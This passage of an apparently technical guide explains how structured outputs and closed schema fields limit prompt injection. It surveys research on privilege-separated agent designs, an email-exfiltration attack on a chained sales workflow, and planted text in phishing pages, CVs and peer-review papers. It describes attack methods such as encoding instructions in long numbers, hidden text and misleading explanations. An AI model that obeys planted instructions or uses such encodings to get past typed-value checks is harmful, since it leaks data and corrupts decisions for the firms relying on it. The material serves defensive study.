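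Information theory measures this freedom in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally available options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. For `summary`, suppose the load step permits 200 characters from printable ASCII, a set of 95 characters that contains the English letters, digits and common punctuation:

```text
closed fields:  log2(80)              ≈     6.3 bits
summary:        200 × log2(95)        ≈ 1,314   bits
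```

The summary can carry about 200 times as many bits as the closed fields combined. The number of possible summaries has 396 digits. A summary can fit the 36-character instruction "Please forward this to your manager." five times.

Zhang and colleagues use a related measure that adds up how much choice, in bits, the mask leaves at each step. Text that the schema fixes, such as a field name, adds zero. If each choice in the ticket schema is a single token, `category` adds 3 bits, `urgency` 2.3 and `refund_requested` 1, for a total of 6.3 again. In one of their examples, a field that accepted any name allowed 32,451 tokens at its first step, which is about 15 bits, more than twice the total for the three closed fields.

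These figures are upper limits. An ordinary English summary uses only a small part of the available capacity, because most character sequences are meaningless. But the 1,314-bit limit holds only if the firm enforces the 200-character maximum, and a larger character set would raise it. The total would also have to include the capacity of `customer_name`.

Counting bits is more useful for deciding whether an output could carry an instruction to another model than for estimating harm. The three closed fields have too little room for an instruction. But if a program pays refunds automatically whenever `refund_requested` is true, the single bit in that field could cost the firm more than a strange summary would.

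### How reliably models follow schemas

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested what happens when developers put a schema in the prompt and check the reply afterwards. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions from two public datasets. Each run had three stages with their own schemas, and a model that failed a check received the error message and up to three more attempts.

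Of 3,997 replies, 1,126 (28.2%) failed validation. This average is misleading because one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 878 of the failures. Its failure rate was 66.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of the nine models, at 3.5%. Retries repaired most failures, and 948 of 973 runs completed all three stages.

In 681 of the failed replies, the model had wrapped its JSON in Markdown code formatting. Removing the formatting made 48% of these replies valid. The others all had a second error, usually text that was too long. The prompt had stated the length limits from the start, but the first error message covered only the unreadable JSON, so the model received no error about length until a later attempt.

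Constrained decoding would prevent the Markdown marks, because the grammar doesn't allow them outside a string. It would not fix the overlong text on a service that doesn't enforce length limits. Some of those limits were also slightly shorter than the text a model tended to write. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 18 length failures, including notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma checked the same replies against higher limits, all 18 passed. A strict limit may still be necessary for other reasons, but the ticket firm should measure some ordinary summaries before deciding to reject any over 200 characters.

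#### Prompts and structured modes compared

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) compared putting the schema in the prompt with using the providers' structured output modes. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each extracted data from 35 PDF documents, for 210 attempts per method. The five schemas had between 12 and 369 fields.

When the schema was in the prompt, 107 replies (51%) were valid, compared with 77 (37%) when structured output was turned on. Constrained decoding can't make a completed reply less valid, but a provider can reject a schema before the model writes anything, and the study counted rejections as failures. All three providers rejected the 31-field résumé schema, although 26 of 42 replies were valid when that schema was in the prompt. No model produced a valid reply for the 369-field schema with either method.

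A firm that loads CVs could easily run into this problem. Anthropic limits a request to 24 optional fields and advises developers to make fields required where possible, because each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. It also recommends simplifying nested structures. The ticket schema has five required fields and no nesting, so it is far below these limits.

The effect on accuracy varied. The table shows the share of fields that each model filled correctly, with invalid replies counted as entirely wrong:

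| Model and documents | Schema in the prompt | Structured output mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, credit agreements | 86.9% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5, research papers | 0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2, research papers | 6.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, credit agreements | 84.6% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, sports results | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following a complex grammar may leave a model with less capacity to understand the document. That could explain GPT-5's decline on credit agreements, but it doesn't explain the large gains on research papers. The test was also small. Each model processed each of the ten credit agreements once with each method, so a single invalid reply could lower a score by about ten percentage points. The results are a good reason to test a complex schema before relying on it, but weak evidence that constrained decoding generally makes models less accurate.

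Results on simpler tasks are more favorable. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) used 100 short instructions, each with its own schema. For every model tested, results were best with a grammar built from the schema, second best with a general JSON grammar, and worst with no grammar. The catalog study by Zinnen and colleagues also found that models run locally needed constrained decoding to guarantee valid JSON.

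These studies measured whether replies had the right format and, in some cases, whether the values were correct. None of them tested security, and none used documents with planted instructions. In Verma's study, a reply that an attacker completely controlled would have counted as a success if it passed validation.

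## Limiting output to numbers and fixed choices

The closed fields in a ticket leave too little room for an instruction, so the firm can use them to protect whatever acts on its tickets. One model reads the email and has no tools. A second model, or an ordinary program, takes the actions but sees only the closed fields. An attacker whose email takes control of the first model can still change a category or a score, but can't pass a new instruction to the second.

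### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an early version of this design for personal assistants. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, such as sending email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because the text may take control of it at any time. A third component, the controller, is ordinary software that runs both models and carries out the actions.

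Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text in place of that name and sends the request to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
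5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the user reads it.

The privileged model receives only the variable names. This resembles a parameterized query because the model writes a command with a placeholder and ordinary software supplies the value afterwards.

The drawback is that the privileged model can't base any decision on the email. It can have a summary displayed, but it can't find out whether the message is urgent. Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

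Willison called the whole proposal "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A planted summary could also persuade the user to copy private data to an outside website.

Values hidden from the privileged model can cause problems too. In an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a quarantined model finds an email address in a piece of text, and the privileged model sends a message there without seeing the address. Planted text can't make the privileged model send an extra message, but it may determine who receives the planned one.

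### Passing typed values back

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, turned Willison's exception into a general design. Privilege separation is an older technique from operating systems, in which a privileged process does the sensitive work and other processes can reach it only through a narrow interface. In the new version, the type of a value decides whether it may pass from the quarantined agent to the privileged one. Four types may pass:

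| Type | Example for a ticket | Why it can't contain an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number | urgency of 4 | it contains no words |
| Decimal number | disputed amount of 39.90 | it contains no words |
| True or false | refund requested | it has two possible values |
| Fixed choice | "billing" | the developer wrote every option |

All other text stays in variables that the privileged agent can't read, as in Willison's design. Jacob and colleagues restrict the quarantined agent to the permitted types with the providers' structured output features, which rely on constrained decoding.

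To give the privileged agent a new instruction, an attacker needs to choose some of the words it reads, and none of the four types allows that. This argument for safety doesn't depend on either model recognizing an attack, so it applies equally to weak and strong models.

The protection from these restrictions depends on how much data passes. The quarantined agent may return several values at once, but Jacob and colleagues set a small upper limit on array length. A long list of numbers can encode text, with one number for each character, so 36 numbers could spell "Please forward this to your manager." The privileged model would have to decode the list and then obey it, which may be unlikely, but a short list cannot hold the message at all.

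The same reasoning applies to a single very long number. JSON sets no limit on the size of an integer, and one with 72 digits can encode that sentence. Jacob and colleagues define the integer type without a size limit, although their shopping agent, for example, uses only scores from 0 to 10. Developers should give every number a range, as the ticket schema does for `urgency`, and enforce it in code if the provider's service doesn't.

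### Tests on shopping, scheduling and bug fixing

Jacob and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with a protected one on each of three tasks in which the acting agent has to learn something from untrusted text.

| Task | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, protected agent | Attack success, ordinary agent | Attack success, protected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
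| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The researchers measured task completion when no attack was in progress. They used one fixed attack text for each task, so a more persistent attacker might have succeeded more often against the ordinary agents. The zero results are more reliable because they follow from the design, and the tests only confirmed them.

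#### Shopping

The shopping agent had to find and buy a product that matched a customer's request in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. The researchers ran each of 500 requests five times. An attacker planted text in one review of the right product to steer the agent away from it.

In the protected version, the quarantined agent read each review separately and returned two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The privileged agent received the median of each score and the number of reviews. The median also limits how far one dishonest reviewer can move the result, though a seller who writes most of the reviews can still control it.

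The protected agent completed slightly more tasks, a difference of only three requests out of 500. The test probably understates the harm of reducing reviews to scores. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o, and the store rewards an agent for matching the requested features and price. An agent could therefore do well while learning little from the reviews. A real shopper might want to know that a shoe runs small, and neither score can include that detail.

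#### Scheduling

The scheduling agent exchanged emails with another person to find a time for a meeting. The researchers simulated 100 pairs of people, each with a week's calendar containing 10 to 30 events. In the attacks, the other person's emails contained planted requests for the private details of those events.

The quarantined agent converted the email thread into a list of suggested times, each chosen from the week's one-hour slots. It stored the meeting's description and location as text that the privileged agent couldn't read. The privileged agent compared the suggested times with the calendar and either accepted one or proposed others. A separate agent wrote the reply. Ordinary software could later copy the description into the calendar.

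This task suits the design well because a meeting time is already a choice from a fixed list. The other person still learns some of the hours when the user is free, as they would when arranging any meeting.

#### Bug fixing

The bug-fixing agent had to repair open-source software using 180 real problem reports from SWE-bench Lite, a standard programming benchmark. The attacker added a request to each report to create an unrelated file, and the ordinary agent did so in 178 cases.

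The protected version needed a more elaborate design:

1. A quarantined agent read the report, explored a copy of the code, and returned the type of bug from a fixed list, the expected size of the repair, and a list of suspicious passages. It identified each passage by a file number, a role from a fixed list, and the first and last line numbers.
2. Ordinary code replaced each file number with the file's name, using a list made before the run.
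3. A planning agent, which had not seen the report, studied a clean copy of the code and wrote three repair plans in plain English.
4. A judging model compared the plans with the report and returned only the number of the best one.
5. The privileged agent carried out that plan on another clean copy.

The numbers in steps 2 and 4 stand for text that the attacker didn't write, so a model that has read the untrusted report can help select a detailed plan without writing any of it.

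Even so, the protected agent fixed only 81 problems, compared with 123 for the ordinary agent. Jacob and colleagues say it did worse because natural language is important in these reports. File and line numbers show where a problem might be, but often not what the program should do instead. Suppose a user reports that a chart's default font is too small and suggests a better size. The bug type "incorrect default value" and a line number would help the agent find the setting, but it would have to guess the new value.

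The researchers consider 45.0% substantial and point out that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 48.0% on SWE-bench Lite without protection. That comparison uses an older model and a somewhat different set of problems. For a team that already uses GPT-5.2, the relevant figure is the loss of about a third of its successful repairs.

The designers also had to test extensively on a separate set of 52 problems before they settled on these fields. Most of that effort would be wasted if a team wanted to automate a task only once, but it could be worthwhile for a task that runs every day.

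### CaMeL and FIDES

Willison added a note to the 2023 proposal in April 2025, saying that a new Google DeepMind system addressed a flaw in it. That system, CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, has the privileged model write a complete program before anything reads the untrusted text. For the ticket firm, a simplified program might look like this:

```python
email = get_email(4471)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this complaint.", email)
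send_email(to="complaints@firm.example", body=summary)
```

Planted text can change the summary, and therefore the body of the message, but it can't add another line to the program or change the address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL also labels data by origin and checks each tool call against a policy. If the program had taken the recipient's address from the customer's email, the label would record that, and a policy could block the message. This fixes the problem in the email address example, where the privileged model used a value with no information about who had chosen it.

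The program can contain conditions, such as what to do if a ticket concerns billing, but the model has to write them in advance. This works for routine tasks but less well for fixing a bug, where the next step depends on what the agent finds. In the design by Jacob and colleagues, a model can see the typed values before deciding what to do. CaMeL can instead track free text to a tool and check whether that tool may receive it.

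Writing the program first takes extra work, because the model has to know in advance what each tool will return. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its structure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, had to add a full description of the return format to every tool in its two benchmarks before the agents could work reasonably well. It describes this as a modest, one-time task. The task would be easy for the ticket firm, which already has a schema for its records.

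CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that features such as dynamic types and exceptions make it hard to establish in advance where information can flow. The paper suggests a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions, which would be easier to analyze, but developers would have to learn it.

FIDES, a Microsoft system by Costa and colleagues, uses information-flow control, which labels data and limits where data with each label may go. According to Jacob and colleagues, Costa's team also suggested that true/false values and fixed choices could safely return to the trusted planner, but did not develop or test the idea.

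| Design | What the software tracks | What can return to the acting model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison's two models | which variables hold untrusted text | variable names and checked categories | the model can seldom act on content |
| Type-directed separation | the type of each returned value | numbers, true/false values and fixed choices | someone has to design the fields |
| CaMeL | the origin of each value | nothing, because the program is already written | policies and documented tool formats |
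| FIDES | labels attached to data | true/false values and fixed choices, as a suggestion | labels and rules for the data |

A firm can combine these methods, for example by using closed fields to choose the action and origin labels to control the accompanying free text.

### OpenAI's advice on chains of agents

Many companies connect several agents so that each one's output becomes the next one's input. Agent Builder, a visual tool that OpenAI released in October 2025, let people do this with little or no programming. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* lists the precautions OpenAI recommended to users, including structured outputs, human approval, recent models and a feature called Guardrails that screens text for attacks. OpenAI also advised users to keep untrusted text out of the developer's instructions.

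PromptArmor, a security company, then attacked a sales workflow that passed free text between its steps. The first agent read submissions to a web form, the second fetched recent contacts from Salesforce, and the third could send email. The researchers planted text in a form submission, and the third agent emailed the contacts to them.

The first agent's reasoning identified the planted text as attempted manipulation and ruled out following it, but concluded that passing it on was acceptable because that was the agent's normal job. A Guardrails check before the third agent used GPT-4.1 mini to look for attacks, but it approved the text. PromptArmor showed that the attack could work but gave no success rate.

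The test also didn't include structured outputs between the steps. How much they would have helped depends on the fields. A schema with a free-text field called `message` would have let the first agent pass on the planted text in valid JSON. If the first agent could return only an industry and a company size, both from fixed lists, the planted text would not have reached the next agent, but the sales emails would have been more generic.

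A list of approved recipients would not have prevented this leak, because the attacker had applied as a sales lead and was supposed to receive an email. It is safer to generate each lead's email in a separate request that contains no other customer's data.

OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder to shut down on November 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Node reference*. The reference's advice about structured data still applies to chains of agents built with other tools, provided that developers take "structured" to mean fields limited to numbers or fixed choices, not just any JSON.

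### Which ticket columns can trigger an action

In the ticket run, the first model already works as a quarantined model, because it has no tools and its output must follow a schema. The firm has to decide what may happen automatically once a row is in the table.

| Column | Who or what uses it | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| `category` | routing program | puts the ticket in one of eight queues |
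| `urgency` | routing program | sets the ticket's place in the queue |
| `refund_requested` | routing program | opens a refund review |
| `customer_name` | support staff and the letter program | none |
| `summary` | support staff | none |

OWASP advises trusting model output no more than text from a public web form, so the firm can ask whether it would let a stranger trigger the action by ticking a box on such a form. Most firms would let a customer's tick beside "I want a refund" open a review, but not pay out money.

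OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing an AI agent with a customer service employee who can grant refunds. Some customers will mislead the employee, so the company's software limits how much any customer can receive. If the ticket firm wants to automate small refunds, it can set such a limit and check the order in its own records. It should also take the refund amount and the account to pay from those records.

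The routing program needs only a few lines:

```python
queue = QUEUES[record["category"]]
add_to_queue(queue, ticket_id, priority=record["urgency"])
if record["refund_requested"]:
    open_refund_review(ticket_id)
```

Ordinary code handles the output here, rather than a second model. The closed fields have only 80 possible combinations, so a developer can decide in advance what should happen for each one, and the code will treat that combination the same way every time.

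#### Holding the name and summary as text

A second model becomes more useful if the firm wants it to draft replies. It could read the closed fields and the customer's delivery record, provided that the record contains no text from outsiders, and write a letter that begins "Dear [CUSTOMER NAME]". Ordinary code then fills in the name:

```python
letter = draft.replace("[CUSTOMER NAME]", record["customer_name"])
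```

The drafting model never reads `customer_name`, so a customer who types an instruction there will only see it repeated in the greeting.

The customer's name must also stay out of later prompts. If another model checks the finished letters for tone, its prompt will contain the customer's text. Willison warned about such chains, in which one model's output becomes part of another's input. The firm can prevent some of these mistakes with database permissions. For example, the `report_assistant` role can't read `customer_name` or `summary`, so a developer who forgets the rule will get an error before any customer text reaches the model.

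Support staff can still read both fields, and an attacker may plant text meant to deceive them too. A summary that asks an employee to call an unfamiliar number is dangerous even if no model acts on it. The dashboard can label the summary as based on a customer's email, so the employee at least knows whose claims it contains.

#### Adding detail with more closed fields

A manager can't learn much about what went wrong from eight categories. The firm could add a `cause` field with 12 choices, such as "wrong address" and "lost by carrier", and a `days_late` field from 0 to 60. The fields would then allow 80 × 12 × 61 = 58,560 combinations, or about 16 bits, which is still less than three typed characters can hold.

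A report assistant could use these fields to explain that late deliveries rose because one carrier lost more parcels, without reading any customer's words. It should receive totals rather than thousands of separate rows, because the rows form an array, and someone who sends many emails could in principle spread a message across it. Totals are also shorter and probably more useful for the report.

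The fields will never cover everything. If many tickets end up under "other", an employee can read a sample of their summaries and add new choices to the schema. The firm will therefore notice a new kind of complaint later than if a model read all the text.

### What closed fields can't do

The guarantee covers only new instructions, so the values can still be false. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading input from their definition of prompt injection, and acknowledge that an attacker could make the quarantined agent return irrelevant information. In the bug-fixing design, that might send the privileged agent to code that has no bug.

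The harm a false value can do depends on the action it triggers, so developers need to review number and fixed-choice fields again whenever someone connects a new action to them, even if the schema hasn't changed.

Other tasks require free text. A translation service has to return sentences, and the Salesforce agent in the ForcedLeak test had to answer whatever questions a sales lead had asked. A firm could restrict such an agent to 50 common questions with prepared answers and send everything else to an employee. That would handle routine inquiries safely, but it would exclude many of the unusual questions that the firm might have wanted a language model to answer.

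When the firm can't avoid free text, it can use the arrangement suggested for the monthly report, in which the model has no tools and ordinary software delivers the result. A customer who submits text for translation could then corrupt only that translation.

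## Well-formed records with false values

Suppose a customer asks when a late parcel of garden gloves will arrive, and the model returns an urgency of 5 where 2 would be right. The 5 passes schema validation and the parameterized insert stores it, so the routing program moves the ticket to the front of the queue.

### Three causes of the same row

The email could have led to that 5 in at least three ways:

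| Cause | What the email contains | What the model does | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | a planted instruction about the score | follows it instead of the firm's instructions | a model that resists such instructions |
| Deception | a false claim that the parcel contains medicine | scores the claim as the firm asked | comparing the claim with the order |
| Honest error | an old message, quoted below the new one, about an urgent problem | scores the wrong message | a more accurate model or a clearer prompt |

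In each case the closed fields look like this:

| `ticket_id` | `category` | `urgency` | `refund_requested` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | delivery | 5 | false |

The row holds the model's answer but not what led to it. Adding a `reason` field would help only sometimes, because the same model would write it after reading the same email, and planted text can influence both the answer and the reason. To find the cause, an employee has to read the original email, which is impractical for 10,000 emails.

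The cause of a false value still matters when the firm chooses a remedy. Training a model to ignore planted instructions won't stop it from treating a false medical claim as true, because the claim isn't an instruction.

Researchers distinguish injection from deception in different ways. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) treats visible false claims in a CV as a problem of truthfulness, not injection. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts hidden text as injection even when it only lists skills. But if injection means making a model depart from its task, a hidden list of invented skills is deception, because the model still judges the CV as asked, using false evidence. Hiding the list makes the deception harder to catch because a recruiter who opens the CV can't see the claims to question them.

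### True or false: phishing detection

A phishing site imitates a well-known brand to steal passwords. Some detection systems ask a model to judge each suspicious page. This closely resembles the ticket run, because in both cases the model reads one untrusted document and returns a true/false value.

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested how often planted text could make that verdict wrong. They built login pages that imitated ten famous brands and inserted each of 25 messages at eight places in the page, producing 2,000 test pages. The models received the page's code, a screenshot and the web address, and had to return JSON with an `is_phishing` field and a rationale. The correct value of `is_phishing` was always `true`, and without planted text every model returned it for all ten brands in five trials. The pages were deliberately easy to recognize as phishing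 because their domain names were random letters.

An attack succeeded if the program could not read the value true from the reply. Verdicts of false, refusals and malformed replies all counted as successes.

| Setup | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Detailed prompt | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| Layered defense | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |

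Detailed instructions on how to examine a page helped GPT-5 a great deal but made Grok worse.

The most effective messages gave an innocent explanation of the page, for example that a university had built it for security training. With the short prompt, these messages succeeded in 58.3% of attempts against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok. Such an explanation need not contain any instruction, so much of the measured harm is closer to deception than to injection.

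#### Disrupting the output format

Other messages were written to stop the detector from getting a usable verdict. They contained requests for a different format or different field names, text that provoked a refusal, or a long and pointless task for the model. In several cases the rationale still described signs of phishing, but the structured part of the reply was unusable.

Constrained decoding would prevent wrong field names and types. If the model refuses or doesn't finish its reply, the outcome depends on how the load step handles the missing verdict. The attack succeeds if the load step treats the page as "not phishing", but causes only delay and expense if it holds the page for an employee. A well-formed verdict of false has no formatting error or missing value for the load step to detect.

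The success rates count both false verdicts and unusable replies, so they probably overstate how often a detector with an enforced schema would store a wrong value.

#### The layered defense

The defense, InjectDefuser, has three parts:

- The prompt marks the page as untrusted data. The markers contain an unpredictable identifier, so the page's author can't imitate them.
- Software looks up the imitated brand's real domain names and adds them to the prompt.
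- Ordinary code checks the reply against the schema, repairs small errors and treats larger ones as possible signs of an attack.

The domain list is the most useful part against a false explanation, because it gives the model evidence that didn't come from the attacker. But somebody has to keep the list up to date, and the published rates don't separate its effect from that of the other parts.

Koide and colleagues also planted text in 25 real phishing pages to make 225 test pages. With the layered defense, attacks succeeded in 8.9% of cases against GPT-5 and 48.0% against Llama. The GPT-5 rate is about 30 times the 0.3% measured on the artificial pages. The two tests used different mixtures of messages, which may explain part of the gap, but a firm should not expect a rate as low as 0.3% on real documents.

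GPT-5 with the defense raised false alarms on 1.2% of 250 legitimate but little-visited websites, about the same as without it. For Gemma, false alarms rose from 6.5% with the short prompt to 25.2%, so some of its apparent improvement may have come from flagging more pages in general.

Narrower extraction tasks were also vulnerable. When GPT-5 only had to name the brand on a page, planted text spoiled the answer in 5 of 40 cases, sometimes by making the model return an organization that didn't exist.

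The study shows that attackers could use such text, but the researchers looked for it on real phishing sites and found no clear examples.

### A label or a rank: CV screening

Some applicants hide text in their CVs. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 CVs that hireEZ, a recruitment software company, had collected between July 2019 and December 2025. Their detector searched for text that software could extract but a reader would hardly see, then used a model to judge whether the text was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

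That figure could be too high or too low. Manual checks suggested that 14% of the flags were false alarms, which would leave about 1,750 real cases. The researchers also found no hidden text in 100 CVs that their detectors had passed, but with a sample that small, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3%.

More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained only hidden content, such as skills, work experience or requirements copied from a job advertisement. The rest, roughly 140 CVs or 7 in every 10,000, contained instructions. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models commonly screened CVs, presumably to mislead ordinary keyword searches.

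Detectors that look for instructions miss most of these cases. PromptGuard, a general-purpose detector, found only 5% of the confirmed cases in a test sample. Comparing the extracted text with the visible page works better because it doesn't depend on the hidden text's content, but it can't catch false statements that are visible on the page.

The hireEZ data did not include hiring decisions, so the study can't show whether any of the hidden text worked.

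#### Changing a label

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*. They had models label each of 150 pairs of job advertisements and candidate profiles from LinkedIn data as "not a match", "potential match" or "strong match". They then planted four kinds of text at four positions in the profile and counted an attack as successful if the label rose. The table shows averages over the four positions.

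| Model | Instruction | Invented experience | Keywords | Altered job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 99.6% | 82.4% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 40.0% | 6.6% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 28.9% | 13.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 50.8% |

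All three labels are fixed choices, so a schema would have accepted every one of these results. Changing the amount of reasoning cut GPT-5 mini's average rate from about 95% to about 21%. A firm that considers turning reasoning down to save money on thousands of records should test how that affects its results.

The attack in the last column claimed that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. It was the most effective one on most models, perhaps because it changed the standard for judging the candidate instead of arguing that the candidate met it.

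The study also shows that it can be hard to judge whether a label is false. With no attack, three of the models agreed on the label for only 96 of 463 pairs. One accepted 80.3% of the candidates as at least a potential match, and another accepted 19.9%. Three annotators with hiring experience did little better, agreeing on 20 of 61 pairs.

Mu and colleagues therefore looked separately at 19 pairs that all three annotators had rejected. Without planted text, the models also rejected 94.7% of these pairs, but under attack they upgraded 42.2%. This is the study's clearest evidence that planted text produced wrong values rather than just tipping borderline cases, though 19 pairs is a small sample.

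The defenses also produced well-formed records with false values, by labeling suitable candidates "not a match". A one-sentence instruction to reject anyone who tried to cheat lowered attack success by about 10 percentage points, but the share of honest candidates accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%. When the researchers also trained a model to recognize planted instructions, attack success fell by 26 points and acceptance of honest candidates fell to 26.8%.

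#### Changing a rank

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank ten artificial CVs for an IT support job. One CV had an added text, either a sentence of general praise or an instruction to rank that candidate above everyone else.

When all ten candidates were equally qualified, the average starting position was 5.5, so the average gain could not exceed 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, candidates gained 4.2 places from the praise and 4.1 from the instruction, which put them at or near the top in most rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, they gained 0.6 places from the praise and 2.4 from the instruction.

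DeepSeek changed the applicant's rank in response to the praise, but this looks more like a ranking error than injection. Applicants routinely praise themselves, and a careful recruiter would ignore the sentence, which contained neither an instruction nor a specific false fact.

Better qualifications only partly protected candidates against applicants who added the instruction. In a pool where half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five, a less experienced candidate who added it gained an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek. The advantage shrank as more applicants added it, and among equally qualified candidates it was close to zero with DeepSeek once about 80% did so.

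### A score: papers under peer review

Other researchers review and usually score a paper before a scientific conference or journal accepts it. Some reviewers give the paper to a language model, often against the rules, and some authors have responded by hiding instructions in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorted examples from public preprints by aim, such as a positive review, a recommendation to accept, or a detailed outline of what to praise.

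It is unclear whether these instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested two of the papers and found that a model gave them average scores of 8.3 and 8 even without the hidden text. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), automated reviewers also scored unaltered papers above the borderline for acceptance, although the machine learning conference ICLR had rejected them. Some authors may have improved their papers after the rejection, so some of the high scores may have been deserved.

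*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) used real review data with human baselines and concluded that simple hidden prompts posed a high risk of manipulation. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test, covering 898 papers from three conferences and 12 models, which returned their reviews in a JSON schema with a numerical rating. The researchers hid one instruction at the start of each paper by altering a font, so that a reader would see a harmless notice while software extracted the instruction.

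They measured the effect only on papers that a model had scored below 8 without the instruction. These are some of the results for ICLR 2025:

| Model | Papers scored below 8 without the instruction | Share of those whose score rose | Share of those that reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 74.3% | 62.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
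| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% |

Without any hidden instruction (the first column of percentages), Gemini 3 Flash gave 86.7% of the papers a score of at least 8, although ICLR had rejected about a quarter of the sample. The instruction raised 62.6% of the remaining 13.3% to that level, or 8.3% of all papers. An editor using this model would probably see more undeserved high scores from its tendency to score high than from hidden text.

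The newer GPT models and Claude Haiku were much more resistant. Their small increases may partly reflect normal variation, since the comparison used one review with the instruction and one without.

Rates also changed sharply between sets of papers, and they depended on where the instruction appeared. The same instruction raised 25.8% of GPT-4o-mini's low scores for ICLR 2025 but 96.4% for NeurIPS 2022, another machine learning conference. With Gemini 3 Flash, an instruction at the end of the paper raised 91% of low scores in one set, more than at any other position tested. A firm can't assume that a rate measured on other documents will apply to its own.

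Li and colleagues note that ICLR now treats hidden instructions to models as research misconduct. A conference can enforce such a rule because it knows its authors and can punish them, which is harder for a firm that accepts email from anyone.

### Making the model harder to mislead

Developers can reduce the success rate of prompt injection by marking untrusted text, training the model to ignore instructions in it, or filtering the text before the model reads it.

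#### Marking data

Spotlighting marks untrusted passages so that the model can distinguish them from its instructions. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the developer's instructions after the untrusted text. Both add little overhead and work with any hosted model, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the untrusted text.

Barach reports that marking alone reduced attack success on CVs from 100% to zero. This is weak evidence about real models, because the test assumed that marking works. It used a simulated screener programmed to obey planted instructions only when they appeared outside the marked area.

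#### Training the model

StruQ, short for structured queries, reserves special markers for the developer and trains the model to follow instructions only in the part of the prompt they identify as trusted. *SecAlign* (2024) uses preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) gives a recipe for building the pairs:

1. Take a task and its data, such as a request to summarize a product review.
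2. Take an unrelated task, such as translating a sentence, and insert it at a random point in the review.
3. Have the original model answer each task separately.
4. Train the model on the combined text to prefer the summary over the translation.

The original model writes both answers, so they differ mainly in which task they address. This helps training change how the model responds to planted tasks without changing much else. Running the trained model takes no extra computation.

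A firm can train an open model this way, but it depends on the provider to train a hosted one. According to *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI trains its models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions, and also uses automated monitoring and outside testing.

#### Filtering the input

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to remove planted instructions before the main model reads the text. The filter receives the untrusted data and the developer's task, which it needs because many requests in ordinary documents are harmless. For example, a summary of an email containing a to-do list should include the items.

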